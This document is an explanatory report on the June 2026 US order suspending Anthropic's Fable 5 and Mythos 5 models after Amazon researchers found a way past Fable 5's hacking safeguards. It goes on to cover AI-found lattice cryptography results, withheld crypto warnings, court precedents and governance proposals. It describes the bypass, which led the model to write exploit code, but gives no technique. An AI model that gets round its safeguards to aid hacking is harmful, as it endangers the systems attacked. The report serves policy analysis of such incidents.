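On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called the government. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe.

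The written order followed at 5:21 p.m., the day after Senator Warner's remark about Mythos. It required a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's employees. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control aimed at specific AI models. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, but gave no basis for the restrictions.

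Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order did much more harm than its wording suggested, because American companies also lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own software.

### The reasons officials gave

The government did not publish its reasons, but officials gave several to journalists. They told Fox Business that the workaround had opened the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, and that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose this kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

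*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who gave a different reason, which was that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The source did not say which group or how it gained access, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

Officials also complained about the company's behaviour. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. According to IAPP, a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given no details in the first call.

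Each of these reasons supports a different measure. If the problem was a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, the government could have demanded a fix, or suspended Fable 5 for all users until Anthropic made one. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos called for investigating the partners' accounts and had little to do with Fable 5. A company's refusal to cooperate is a reason to compel it, but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

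An order based on nationality fits none of them well. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while a British bank would have lost a means of defending itself. Officials may have chosen an export control because they had few other legal ways to act that quickly.

### Anthropic's account and the experts' letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find the same ones. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model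 Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the reported bypass gave an attacker almost nothing beyond the baseline. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had a great deal to lose because it had recently filed for a stock market listing. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after receiving it from Anthropic, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to what the report contained. The government did not publish a comparison with other models, which could have settled the question.

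Officials could have made the better argument that safeguards that fail in a minor way within two days may soon fail in a serious way. That is a separate claim with its own probability. The main evidence against it is that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised a letter in which security experts asked the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security and a former NSA official responsible for AI. The signatories argued that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that the bypass had only enabled the kind of code review defenders need, and that Chinese open-weight models were just months behind. They accepted that the government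 could restrict AI models, but wanted any restrictions to be based on scientific evidence and to go no further than public safety required.

Even some opponents of the order criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

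The signatories also argued that Mythos was nothing special, while Anthropic said that Mythos 5 found and exploited flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5 was safe because its safeguards held. If Anthropic was right about Mythos, a complete bypass of Fable 5 would have been serious, and any mistake the government made was about how much this bypass let users do.

### Which parts were public

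The letter from Commerce was confidential until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreign nationals from all countries and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

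| Part | In the government's letter | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| System | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic explained how the two differ |
| Capability | Not stated | Finding known flaws (Anthropic), or full hacking abilities (unnamed officials) |
| Actor | All foreign nationals, under a rule about certain countries' military intelligence | A suspected group linked to China (one unnamed source) |
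| Mission | Not stated, beyond the rule's general category | Nothing |

Only the system was fully public. Secrecy can explain some of the gaps, such as the missing identity of the suspected group, but hardly all. Officials were willing to describe the capability to reporters, so they could presumably have described it in a signed statement that others could check.

On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for the missing parts: the factual basis for the risk, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

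### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order in a letter that allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

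Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often than before. A supporter of the order can call this a success, since the company fixed something it had at first dismissed. Whether it would have done so without a shutdown depends on whose account of the phone calls is correct.

The published terms don't include a test that a model has to pass or specify which circumstances would bring the restrictions back, so another developer can't tell from them whether its own model risks a similar order. Lutnick's public explanation, as Fortune (2026) reported it, was that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean many different things.

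Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. It rates how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The June finding would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Because the scale measures uplift and ease of use, a government would still have to consider the actor and the mission.

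### The lattice results of November 30

Cryptographers handled another alarming AI result quite differently that autumn. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because a large quantum computer could break older systems such as RSA. On November 16, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of new results about lattices, including an attack. Anthropic published the results on November 30. The same day, the reviewers published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

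The assessment separates the systems that the results concern:

| System | What the reviewers reported |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards that use structured lattices | A new quantum attack applies in theory, but costs vastly more than the best earlier attacks |
| Systems that use unstructured lattices | No better attack, and some results support their security |
| All mainstream lattice systems, against ordinary computers | No better attack |

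The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with *n*, the size of each structured block in a lattice, than cryptographers had expected. It takes about *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps, where *c* is constant for a fixed number of blocks. As a simplified example, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by about 130,000 if an attack takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, but by 2^256, a number with 78 digits, if it takes 2^*n* steps.

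However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. For their smallest versions, the reviewers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which no conceivable machine could perform. They expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever make it practical.

Based on these details, they recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. They also advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine systems based on different mathematics, and to design software so that one system can quickly replace another. On December 3, NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said it remained confident in them and urged organisations to speed up the transition.

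The outside review took 14 days, while the order on Fable 5 was in force for 18. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commerce Department. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, and publishing this one endangered nobody because the attack needs a machine that doesn't exist. Fable 5 was already in public use, so publishing the bypass might have helped attackers. But a few outsiders could have examined the bypass in confidence, as the cryptographers did with the lattice results.

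### A warning with the details withheld

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, American agencies issued a warning that did require secrecy. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant systems and to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but did not say anyone had broken those methods.

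At first it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant the lattice results. If lattice cryptography had a serious weakness, an organisation might sensibly wait before adopting standards built on it, but if the weakness was in older systems, it should adopt those standards faster. A careful reader could guess the answer from the NSA's guidance, which left the lattice standards unchanged.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI removed the doubt by jointly stating that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates, but said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

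The statement still doesn't say which systems have the weaknesses or how much computing power an attack would need, so outsiders can't judge how urgent the danger is. But most organisations can act without those details. President Trump's executive order in June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems, so the warning was about how fast to carry out an existing plan. Naming the unaffected systems gave attackers little help and helped defenders avoid a serious mistake.

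### How courts treat security claims

Courts generally defer to the government on national security, but they can still ask what the government is claiming. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and some of its users had argued that the law violated freedom of speech.

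The government named all four parts in public. The system was TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, and the capability was collecting data about them and their contacts. The actor was the Chinese government, which could compel ByteDance to hand the data over. The missions included tracking federal employees, gathering material for blackmail and spying on companies. The government did not have to prove that China had already used TikTok in this way. The judges gave substantial weight to the government's prediction, partly because officials often have to act on incomplete evidence.

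The government had also submitted classified evidence, but the Court based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because TikTok's lawyers could not have answered evidence they weren't allowed to see. The case is a good example of a precise claim about an uncertain harm, but it is weaker evidence that the danger was urgent, since President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025.

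In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, giving more weight to the military's control over its purchases during a conflict than to the company's financial losses.

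The suit was still under way in mid-June, according to Albergotti. Both rulings were provisional, so anyone citing them should check for a later decision. Judge Lin's reasoning can still help test other claims. A supplier that openly refuses certain uses may be inconvenient, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. To call it a security risk, the government also needs evidence that the supplier would secretly interfere with a system or let an adversary do so.

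A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on Fable 5, arguing that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is not an "export" because the user never receives the model. Harvard Law Review found the government's legal basis novel and uncertain. This dispute is about the department's powers, so a court could uphold or rule against an order without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

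### How to act early

Congress is considering bills that would give officials more explicit powers. Mailyn Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, describe one that would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models, and warn that the word "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about difficult choices. A law of this kind could require officials to publish a notice when they act. For an emergency like the one in June, it might read:

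> We are suspending public access to version V of this model for 30 days. Someone has found a way past its safeguards. We see a 10 to 25 percent chance that, without the suspension, a foreign intelligence service would use the model within that time to disable an electricity company's network that it could not disable with other available models. Two cleared experts from outside this department will review the evidence within five days. The suspension will end after 30 days unless we publish a new finding, or sooner if a repaired version passes the government's tests.

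Attackers would learn from this notice that a bypass exists, but that was already widely known on the evening of June 12. The public would learn the four parts, the baseline and the probability, and could compare the expected benefit with the harm from the suspension.

Reviewers with security clearances make it harder for officials to use secrecy to hide weak evidence. These reviewers need enough technical skill to repeat the comparison with other models, and the right to say publicly whether the evidence supports the notice. If the department chooses them, it may pick people who agree with it, so it would be better for a court or a congressional committee to choose them.

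Officials should also prefer measures they can undo. A company can switch a hosted model back on, although by then its customers may have moved to a supplier that the US government can't shut down. Nobody can undo an open-weight release, so officials can justify a short delay before one with weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a hosted model that many people depend on.

If a restriction has an expiry date, the government must justify extending it. Lutnick's order instead applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had to persuade officials to end it. But expiry dates can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Renewal should therefore require evidence that has emerged since the last decision, and preferably a different reviewer.

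Incident reports can supply some of that evidence. As in Ortega's national security case, each report should identify the claim it supports or weakens. Anthropic already has a duty to report malicious activity, but officials should also have to report what they found, including when they found nothing. In June, officials could have started with Anthropic's records. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and the model had been public for only three days. A search could have shown whether anyone besides the researchers had used the technique, and for what.
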